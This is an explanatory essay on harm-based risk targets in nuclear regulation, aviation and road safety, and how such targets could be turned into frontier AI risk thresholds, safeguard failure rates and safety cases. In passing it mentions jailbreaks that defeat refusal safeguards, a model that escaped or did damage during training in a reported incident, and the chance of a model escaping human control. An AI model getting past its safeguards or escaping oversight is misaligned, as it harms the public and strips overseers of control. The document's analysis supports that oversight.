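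Operators must still make any reasonably practicable improvement when the risk is below the broadly acceptable level, although ONR's inspectors may stop pressing for improvements there and spend their time on greater dangers. Operators also can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify falling below established good practice. So British regulators use the industry's practice to raise safety, but the upper risk level doesn't depend on it.

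ONR expects new plants to meet at least the upper level. Older plants may exceed it for a time, but the operator has to show that no practicable improvement is available in the short term, and inspectors should consider shutting the plant down. The targets are mostly guides for inspectors, not legal limits. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles* reports that a revision presented in 2007 renamed the "Basic Safety Limit" the "Basic Safety Level" and made it a target to meet as far as reasonably practicable, which softened the rule without changing the number.

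### Nuclear power in the United States: 0.1 percent of other risks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on a numerical safety goal after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years and finalized the policy in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes this history.

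The Commission started from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. It turned this into two limits:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

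The Commission considered 0.1 percent low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry.

In 1986, accidents killed about 40 in every 100,000 Americans, so the first limit came to about 1 in 2.5 million per year. By 2022 they killed about 68 in 100,000, largely because of drug overdoses. Read literally, the target would have allowed 70 percent more nuclear risk, because it is defined relative to other accident risks.

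The Commission also said that nuclear power's risks to society should be "comparable to or less than" those of competing ways to generate electricity. An advisory committee had earlier proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the bottom of its estimated range of 10 to 200 deaths from coal pollution. The Commission added a second condition, that nuclear plants must not add significantly to society's other risks, so being no more dangerous than coal was not enough.

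#### From deaths to reactor parts

An engineer can't design a pump to meet a limit on cancer deaths ten miles away, so the NRC needed intermediate targets. It first tried to limit large releases of radioactive material to one per million reactor-years. After several years its staff concluded that, however they defined "large", this target would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the limits on deaths. They gave up on the target in 1993.

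The NRC uses two simpler targets instead. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten of those accidents. Together, the targets allow about one accident with a failed containment per 100,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a plant meets the 1986 limit on prompt deaths if the average person within a mile has no more than a 4 percent chance of being killed in such an accident. Having two targets also prevents a designer from relying entirely on a strong core or a strong building.

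The NRC uses these goals to judge whether its regulations are adequate. It does not use them to license individual plants, because it considered the risk estimates too uncertain. A sample of plants it reviewed in 1990 did better than the limits on deaths, which the Commission said might or might not mean its regulations were stricter than necessary.

Meeting the goals can also end the search for improvements. The NRC can normally require an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the change would make the plant substantially safer and the gain justifies the cost, and it uses the goals to screen out changes with smaller gains. A British operator must keep looking for improvements even after meeting such goals.

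### Road safety: speeds that people survive

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Planners accept that people will make mistakes and aim to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. The engineering method based on this principle is called the Safe System.

A car at 50 km/h carries 2.8 times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 30 km/h. The designer has to keep the energy that reaches a person below what the body can withstand, by slowing the car, separating it from people or making it absorb the impact.

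Grembek and colleagues describe a widely used model by the researcher Per Wramborg, which gives the impact speed at which about 10 percent of crashes are fatal. Planners can use it to match a road's speed to the crashes that the road makes possible:

| Possible crash | Speed with about a 10 percent chance of death | A change that would allow faster traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 30 km/h | Separate paths and crossings |
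| A car hits the side of another | 50 km/h | A junction without crossing traffic |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h | A barrier between the directions |

Despite the word "zero", this rule allows some risk, because a pedestrian hit at the speed limit could still die.

The numbers are also less reliable than their influence suggests. Wramborg's paper gives no source for its curves, although planners in Australia and New Zealand adopted them. A 2010 review of 11 studies of pedestrian deaths found only two with robust methods, and the studies gave very different risks at 50 km/h. The 2019 meta-analysis puts the risk to pedestrians at 30 km/h at half Wramborg's figure. The figure for head-on crashes is more doubtful, because Wramborg ranked them the least dangerous kind of collision between cars and a 2016 study of severe injuries ranked them the most dangerous.

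#### Sweden

Swedish road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to about 230 in 2023, even though traffic grew. But they had already fallen from 772 in 1990 to 537 in 1996, before Vision Zero existed, and they rose to 591 in 2000. Sweden missed its first interim target of no more than 270 deaths in 2007 by a wide margin, recording 471. It met the next target, no more than 220 deaths in 2020, with 204, though the pandemic helped a little.

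The best evidence that the method works comes from individual changes. Sweden rebuilt many wide two-lane roads with a cable barrier down the middle and a passing lane that alternates between the two directions. Deaths on those roads fell by roughly three-quarters. The barrier prevents head-on collisions even when drivers speed or fall asleep.

#### Wales and Helsinki

In September 2023 Wales lowered the default speed limit on streets in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph (about 32 km/h). In the first few months, average speeds on main through roads fell by about 2.4 mph, or 0.24 mph for each 1 mph cut in the limit, which is within the range of earlier studies. In the year after the change, police recorded about a quarter fewer casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads combined than in the year before it.

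If traffic had averaged 29 mph before the change, the usual formula would predict about 16 percent fewer injury crashes. The larger fall may be partly due to chance or an existing trend, but it still suggests that a limit can reduce harm even when many drivers exceed it.

Helsinki has gone further by combining 30 km/h limits on more than half its streets with narrower roads, cameras and good public transport. In July 2025 the city completed a year without a traffic death. One year at zero is partly chance, because Helsinki usually has only a few deaths a year, but it had about 30 a year in the 1980s.

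### Objections to fixed targets

#### The numbers are arbitrary

The figures of 0.1 percent and one in a million do not follow from physics, and the NRC considered widely different proposals. An industry group suggested limiting a nearby resident's yearly risk of death to 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed a design target a thousand times lower, 1 in 100 million, along with an upper bound of 1 in 10,000. The Commission's limit on prompt deaths fell between the industry group's figure and Starr's design target.

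This objection is correct, but it applies at least as strongly to practice-based thresholds. The 85 in the 85th percentile rule is no less arbitrary, and following the rule hides the choice of how many deaths to accept, which a harm target lets the public see and dispute. The exact number also matters less in the British structure, because an operator's duty to reduce risk doesn't begin or end at either level.

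#### They cost too much

Before Wales changed its speed limit, the Welsh Government estimated that longer journeys would cost about £4.5 billion over 30 years. Nearly 470,000 people signed a petition against the change, in a country of about 3 million. The government later allowed councils to restore 30 mph on some main roads.

A harm target can take costs into account, as the British test of gross disproportion shows. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem (a unit of collective radiation dose) that a measure prevented. But its advisers worried that cost-benefit analysis would dominate decisions, because costs are usually easier to quantify than rare disasters.

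Concern about cost is now driving proposed changes to US nuclear rules. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). It also proposed dropping its 50-year-old principle of keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable (ABC News, *regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, 2026). *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) traces this change to a push by President Trump, whose administration wants a nuclear revival. The change was still a proposal in late August. Without the principle, a plant would have less reason to reduce doses already below the legal limit. A fixed target does not shift with industry practice, but a government can still change it.

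#### Nobody can check them for rare events

About 100 American reactors have run for 40 years since the NRC adopted its goals, or some 4,000 reactor-years, without a core meltdown. The chance of such a record would be 67 percent if the true rate were exactly at the target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and still 37 percent if the rate were two and a half times as high, so 40 years without a meltdown isn't enough to distinguish between the two rates.

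Worldwide, five power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, well above the American target, though the figure covers reactors with very different designs and regulators.

Engineers partly get around the rarity of disasters by measuring the more common failures that can lead to them. A pump may fail once a year somewhere in a large industry, so its failure rate is known, and a model combines many such rates to estimate the probability of a disaster. The estimate omits any risk that the model leaves out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission excluded sabotage from its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and its advisers could not find a good way to account for how well staff run a plant.

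Companies may also adjust their assumptions until the estimate meets the target. ONR warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over small refinements to a calculation, because bringing an estimate just within the target doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. Where a plant only just meets a target, inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate. The FAA's ban on single failures also helps, because an inspector can check it without knowing any probability.

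#### People ignore them

Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015 and aimed to end traffic deaths by 2025. Annual traffic deaths rose from fewer than 200 in 2015 to more than 300 in 2023. The city left most of its wide, fast main roads unchanged despite the target.

A target does little by itself, just as a speed limit sign does little on a road whose design encourages speeding. Rebuilding the road works better, but it costs more and takes decades across a whole network, which helps explain why Sweden missed its first interim target.

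### What made the targets workable

Aviation and nuclear regulators could base their calculations on failure data. British officials working on Concorde could estimate an accident rate from crashes over the millions of hours that airliners had already flown. Road planners have even more data, since thousands of pedestrians are hit every year. Nuclear engineers had few accidents to draw on, but they had long records of valve, pump and generator failures.

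Licensing made companies do the calculations. A manufacturer must have a new airliner certified by the regulator before airlines can fly it, and a company needs a licence to run a nuclear power station in Britain. The company therefore has to show that its design is safe enough, and it bears the cost of delay if it can't.

The regulator also has to be willing to say no. After the second 737 MAX crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days. The FAA was one of the last to act, and it kept the aircraft out of service for 20 months. Starr argued that nuclear plant owners had a strong financial reason to prevent a meltdown, since it would destroy their plant. But he accepted that regulators had to insist on containment buildings and remote sites, which protect the public but not the owner's investment.

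Planners don't approve individual car journeys or decide whether a driver speeds, but a road authority can refuse to build or keep a street where ordinary mistakes kill people. Sweden used this power when it installed barriers, while Los Angeles rarely used it.

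## From a harm target to an AI threshold

AI has almost none of the failure records that made harm targets workable in aviation and nuclear power, and few regulators can stop a model's release. Researchers have still proposed ways to turn a tolerable level of harm into rules AI developers could follow. They agree on most of the method but disagree about how far a developer should trust the results.

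### Two proposed methods

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, describes two ways to use a risk threshold. A company can estimate a model's risk before release and compare it with the threshold, as companies do in most industries. Or it can use the threshold earlier, to work out which abilities would make a model too dangerous without certain safeguards. Those abilities become its capability thresholds.

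For now, they recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than tests of ability. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. They still expect that setting a risk limit in advance will discourage motivated reasoning, in which a company with a finished model decides that whatever risk the model poses must be acceptable.

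*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter method. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then works out, step by step, how harm could happen, and uses that to set two measurable thresholds, one for the model's ability (such as its score on hacking tasks) and one for the safeguards (such as the share of misuse attempts they stop).

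Any two of these three quantities determine the third. If the tolerance stays the same and the model becomes more capable, the safeguards have to improve by a calculable amount. A developer that can't improve them enough must pause development. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the worst dangers, so in practice a developer may be able to adjust only its model's capabilities.

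An ordinary test score doesn't show how much harm a model could do, so Campos and colleagues would start with a specific harm and design the test around it. For example, they would ask experts which hacking tasks a model must be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points, then test models on those tasks. Developers could do most of this work before the final training run, so it need not delay a release by much.

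### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a particular AI-enabled attack, and divides that allowance equally among five developers. Each may contribute 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. For each developer, the yearly chance of an attack is approximately

N × f × q

where N is the number of attempts per year to misuse its model for the attack, f is the share of attempts in which its safeguards fail, and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds once they have failed. Only attacks that would have failed without the model count.

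If N is 200 and q is 1 in 10,000, the highest acceptable failure rate is

f = 0.00002 ÷ (200 × 0.0001) = 0.001

So the safeguards may fail in at most 1 attempt in 1,000.

The formula also gives a capability threshold. A model with no safeguards has an f of 1, so it stays within the allowance only if q is at most 1 in 10 million. The developer needs safeguards for any model that gives attackers a better chance than that.

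If a rival's safeguards fail 1 time in 20 and the developer relaxes its own to match, the developer's yearly contribution rises to 0.001, fifty times its allowance. If all five developers did the same, the total chance would be 1 in 200 per year instead of 1 in 10,000.

The least certain number here is q, so it is worth seeing what happens if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction:

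| Chance that an attempt succeeds once safeguards fail | Highest acceptable failure rate | Risk from matching the rival, compared with the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 times |

If attempts are ten times more likely to succeed than the developer thought, its safeguards have to be ten times better. A developer that built them to the original standard would be at ten times its allowance without knowing it. But matching the rival is unacceptable in every row of the table, and would be acceptable only if q were 1 in 500,000 or lower, which is one-fiftieth of the original estimate.

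The developer would then have to show that its safeguards meet the standard. To be 95 percent confident that they fail less than 1 time in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 independent, realistic test attempts without a failure. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 attempts. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra's refusals failed about 1 time in 12, although OpenAI had other protections behind them.

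Real attempts may not be independent either, because attackers share tricks. If someone published a jailbreak that completely defeated the safeguards for one day a year, that day alone would bring the year's average failure rate to 1 in 365, almost three times the limit. How quickly a developer notices and fixes a jailbreak may therefore matter as much as how well its safeguards usually score on tests.

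### Choosing the harm and the number

Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance that combines probability and severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they suggest limiting the probability of a described event, such as a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At 10 percent per year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 65 percent. A yearly limit should therefore be stated with the equivalent probability over a longer period.

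Multiplying probability by severity can also hide differences people care about. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 10 deaths have the same expected toll, but a society might never recover from the larger disaster. One solution is to set separate limits for harms of different sizes, as British nuclear regulators do.

Numbers from other industries are hard to apply to AI. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit applies to each flight-hour, and AI has no obvious equivalent. If a regulator applied the limit to each conversation, a chatbot with a billion conversations a day could meet it and still cause an average of one catastrophe a day.

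Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards, and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* presents these as moral trade-offs that better data can't settle. For example, a model that helps a few attackers might also help thousands of vaccine researchers, and a limit on harm alone would not count that benefit.

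For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024 and got responses from 166. Respondents generally agreed that thresholds need a justification, but reached no consensus on how to justify particular ones. The possible grounds for a risk threshold included cost-benefit analysis, expert opinion, public preferences and limits from other industries. The survey had no direct question about whether thresholds suit AI at all, so its results may overstate support for them.

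Developers' existing thresholds rarely include a number. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but doesn't define "severe". Stelling and colleagues scored a framework with this wording at 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance. They suggest that a company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and an amount of damage.

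*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* places the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or measures dangers. It also separates problems that need new science from those where people know what to do and haven't done it. By that distinction, estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is mostly a scientific problem. But a developer could choose a limit before it knew how to measure the risk, so gaps in the science don't excuse a developer that hasn't said how much risk it would accept.

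### Dividing the allowance among developers

The five equal shares in the worked example are simple, and they resemble the way Concorde's regulators gave each type of failure an equal share of the total. But AI developers differ much more in size. Suppose the same 1,000 yearly attempts are spread unevenly, with 600 on the most popular model and 100 on each of the others:

| | Attempts per year | Highest failure rate with equal shares | Highest failure rate with shares in proportion to attempts |
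|---|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | 600 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each of the other four | 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

Equal shares require the strongest safeguards from the largest company, which is probably the most able to provide them. But smaller companies can then run weaker safeguards, and attackers may move to them. Those companies would then receive more attempts than the calculation assumed and exceed their shares. A company could also gain by splitting in two, since each half would get a full share.

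Proportional shares avoid both problems, because every developer has to meet the same failure rate. But a fixed failure rate doesn't limit total risk. If attempts doubled across the industry, the risk would double even though every company still complied. A regulator would have to lower the permitted failure rate whenever use of the models grew.

New companies raise a similar difficulty. With equal shares, a sixth developer would cut each existing developer's allowance by a sixth, and a system that reserved nothing for newcomers would protect the existing companies from competition. A developer with four models would also have to divide its share among them, unless it showed that the same attackers were using all four.

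The expected harm also depends on how a company releases a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the estimated harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's servers, less than 1 for a model with restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for an open-weight model, because anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards. If attackers could remove every safeguard in the worked example, 200 attempts a year would give a 2 percent yearly chance of an attack, which is 200 times the allowance for the whole industry. Nobody could publish the weights of such a model and still meet the target.

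### Estimating probabilities without accident records

Anterola and colleagues use much the same formula as the worked example, but also include the harm from each successful attack. For each route an attacker could take, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

Their results depend heavily on how much is already known about each danger. Cybercrime has the most data, but even their starting estimate of its global cost is uncertain, at about $500 billion a year with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure AI models' ability with a test in which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network built for testing. They chose the other inputs themselves for illustration, including the number of attempts and the effect of each kind of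 release, so their cyber figures show how to do the calculation but not where the threshold should be.

For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number. The attempt was still useful, because it identified which evidence is missing.

They don't use expected harm for automated AI research, because such research could worsen many dangers and has no single route to disaster. They would instead measure the pace of AI progress, establish a trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They would need to fix the trend at a particular date, because a trend recalculated after each acceleration would drift upward, as speed limits can.

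Estimates of q are especially fragile because an attack has many steps. If an attack has five steps and each has a 16 percent chance of succeeding once the previous step has, the whole attack succeeds about 1 time in 10,000. If the true chance is 25 percent, it succeeds about 1 time in 1,000. An expert could easily mistake 25 percent for 16 percent, and doing so at every step produces the tenfold error in the worked example.

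A more basic problem is that analysts may leave out a route to disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* was the first large-scale study to combine the probabilities of smaller failures. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that this approach assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail. That is harder for general-purpose AI models, because people use them for an open-ended range of tasks and their mistakes can look like correct answers. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the researchers conclude that there is no agreement on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is, although the EU's code of practice requires companies to use it.

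Newer methods are meant to show the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, where the probability of each event can depend on earlier ones. The researchers sample from the network to see how the results vary, identify which factors cause most of the uncertainty, and compare human estimates with those from language models. Jackson and colleagues describe another method, which sorts risks into broad bands and records the assumptions behind each. Developers can revise a Bayesian network as test results and incidents come in, but experts still have to supply many of its initial values, which they find hard to estimate accurately.

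### Adding a safety margin

Using the middle estimate would be too lenient for a developer that doesn't know q. Suppose the three values in the first table are equally likely. Their average is about 1 in 2,700, nearly four times the middle value, because the highest value is much larger than the other two. To keep its average risk within the allowance, the developer would need safeguards that fail at most once in 3,700 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 under the middle estimate. This stricter limit comes from averaging the three values and includes no extra caution. To stay within the allowance even in the worst of the three cases, the developer would need a limit of 1 in 10,000.

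It also needs a margin for routes to harm that nobody has thought of. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, criticise developers for listing the dangers they can foresee and treating the list as the total risk. A developer could reserve half its allowance for unknown dangers, which would halve the failure rate it permits for known ones. The choice of half is arbitrary, but a developer that reserves nothing is in effect assuming that its list is complete.

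Tests of ability also need a margin, because they show only the minimum a model can do. Users may later find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further. A developer can allow for this by requiring stronger safeguards at a score below the calculated threshold.

These margins multiply. A factor of ten for q, three for the number of attempts and two for unknown routes would tighten the limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 60,000. That might keep a useful model off the market even though nobody deliberately chose so strict a limit. If each analyst states their margin, whoever makes the final decision can see how much of the strictness comes from evidence and how much from caution.

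### Whether a doubtful number is worse than none

A sceptic can reasonably reply that nobody knows these probabilities, so the calculation only makes guesswork look scientific. A company that wanted to release a model could set q at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, defend the choice with a panel of experts, and relax its safeguards tenfold. The danger would be the same, but the company could cite the number as evidence of safety. Any route to harm missing from the calculation would count as zero risk. On this view, a wrong estimate is worse than no estimate, because it discourages people from looking further.

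Many supporters of risk thresholds accept part of this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* advises against using thresholds as a strict rule, partly because they may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Participants in the 2024 survey also worried that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

A developer that refuses to give a number still accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model. Campos and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards implies a risk tolerance, but one that most outsiders can't work out. Collman and colleagues argue that sound engineering means putting a number on uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and then updating it. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimated chance of a catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would halt.

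They also suspect that AI companies avoid such estimates because an honest total would alarm investors and lawmakers. They believe superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest numbers to support their case for stopping. But their argument for publishing the numbers doesn't depend on that belief, since a company that thinks the risk is low could use the same numbers to prove its critics wrong.

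A guess is most harmful when a company publishes it as a single figure. If the company gives a range, readers can see whether the decision depends on where in it the true value lies. In the worked example, a hundredfold range for q was enough to rule out matching the rival, but not to show whether safeguards that fail 1 time in 2,000 were good enough. Those safeguards would use half the allowance if q were 1 in 10,000 and five times the allowance if it were 1 in 1,000. Rough estimates are therefore more useful for identifying very weak safeguards than for showing that strong ones are sufficient.

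Even a range can be too wide to help. If experts' estimates of the chance that a model escapes human control ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, almost any limit would fall within that range. When estimates vary that much, the objection is largely correct, and a developer needs some other way to justify going ahead.

### Strong arguments and safety cases

An alternative is to state the standard in words. Anthropic's current policy, for example, refers to a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. This avoids false precision, and it lets a developer use evidence that doesn't fit into a formula, such as research into how a model reasons. But two reviewers could disagree about whether the same argument is strong, with no agreed way to settle it.

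An earlier version of Anthropic's policy shows how such a standard can fail. In March 2025, the company promised a "compelling case" that it had not left out any threat posing a substantial risk. But it made no commitments about highly persuasive models, because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues object that not understanding a danger well is no reason to think it is small. They would accept the omission only if Anthropic had supported a claim that the risk was below a stated percentage.

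A safety case gives the argument more structure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Safety-critical industries have long relied on such arguments.

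In the worked example, the main claim might be that the model adds at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of the attack each year. The smaller claims would be that attackers make at most 200 attempts a year, that the safeguards stop all but 1 in 1,000 of them, and that few of the attempts that get past the safeguards succeed. Usage records could support the first claim, a test with 3,000 attempts the second, and laboratory trials the third. A reviewer who doubted the usage records could see how much of the conclusion depended on them.

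OpenAI supports this approach but doesn't think AI developers can fully carry it out yet. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company says that no frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves.

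Applying the requirement to training improves on rules that cover only release, because a model can escape or do damage during training, as OpenAI's July incident showed. But a developer that proceeds with documentation that falls short of a safety case still needs a rule for when the evidence is too weak to proceed.

A safety case also requires a limit. Its purpose is to show that a system is "acceptably safe", so someone has to decide what is acceptable before anyone can judge the argument. Under the framework Google DeepMind published in February 2025, one of the company's own governance bodies decided whether a safety case was adequate for general release. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse approval would be a much stronger check.

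### When rivals ignore the target

A harm target that binds only one company may just shift the risk to other companies. In the worked example, suppose one developer meets the 1 in 1,000 limit while the safeguards of the other four still fail 1 time in 20. Suppose also that 56 percent of the people it stops then try a rival's model, as in the earlier example of attackers switching. The total yearly chance of an attack falls by only 8 percent, from 0.005 to about 0.0046, which is still 46 times the level society accepted.

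So one company can't meet a target for the whole industry, and the careful developer may lose business for a modest gain in safety. This is a good argument for binding every developer, but a weaker one against having a target, because without a target nobody would know that the total was 46 times too high. From a threshold based on industry practice, we would learn instead that four of the five companies had normal safeguards.

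Anterola and colleagues would address the problem with common minimum thresholds and a shared way to measure them. They argue that companies can currently claim similar commitments while applying very different tests, so a company with a weak threshold puts pressure on the rest. A common minimum would let auditors see these differences, and companies could still set stricter limits for themselves. Enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit and penalise.

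Developers have asked for something similar. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind, and that it says its own pause in training came "at a real competitive cost". In its proposal, OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

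Until such rules exist, a careful developer might go ahead because stopping alone would achieve little. If so, it should still report that the target has not been met. Changing the target to match its decision would hide the failure that the shared rules are supposed to fix.

### Who may choose the number

Choosing a tolerable level of risk partly means choosing who bears it. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the level through democratically legitimate processes, as they do in other dangerous industries. Until a regulator does, they want developers to publish their own tolerance, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. A published tolerance would be better than an implied one, but the company would still be choosing it.

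Schuett and colleagues report that respondents to the 2024 survey generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, and that outsiders should be able to verify them and governments to enforce them. Most wanted neither companies nor governments to decide alone. But when many groups agree on a number, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it.

The worked example suggests a division of labour. Developers know most about their models and safeguards, so they are well placed to estimate f. Security agencies may know more about how many people are attempting an attack, and independent scientists can test how often attempts succeed. This expertise doesn't qualify any of them to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance is acceptable. A legislature could choose that figure, or appoint a body to choose it after public hearings, and leave the calculation to specialists.

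The people who choose a rule should also know which moral view it is based on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* observes that a limit on expected harm draws mainly on the idea of maximising overall welfare. Someone who cares more about individual rights might insist that no group face much more danger than others, whatever the average. Both concerns can shape a rule. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where the people at risk are in schools, hospitals or prisons.

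OpenAI also accepts that companies shouldn't decide everything. In Constantin's account, its proposal lets society decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But society has no single government, and an engineered disease wouldn't stop at the border of the country that had accepted the risk. If three countries each allowed their own developers a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a pandemic, everyone in the world would face a yearly risk of about 3 in 10,000, including people in countries that were never consulted.
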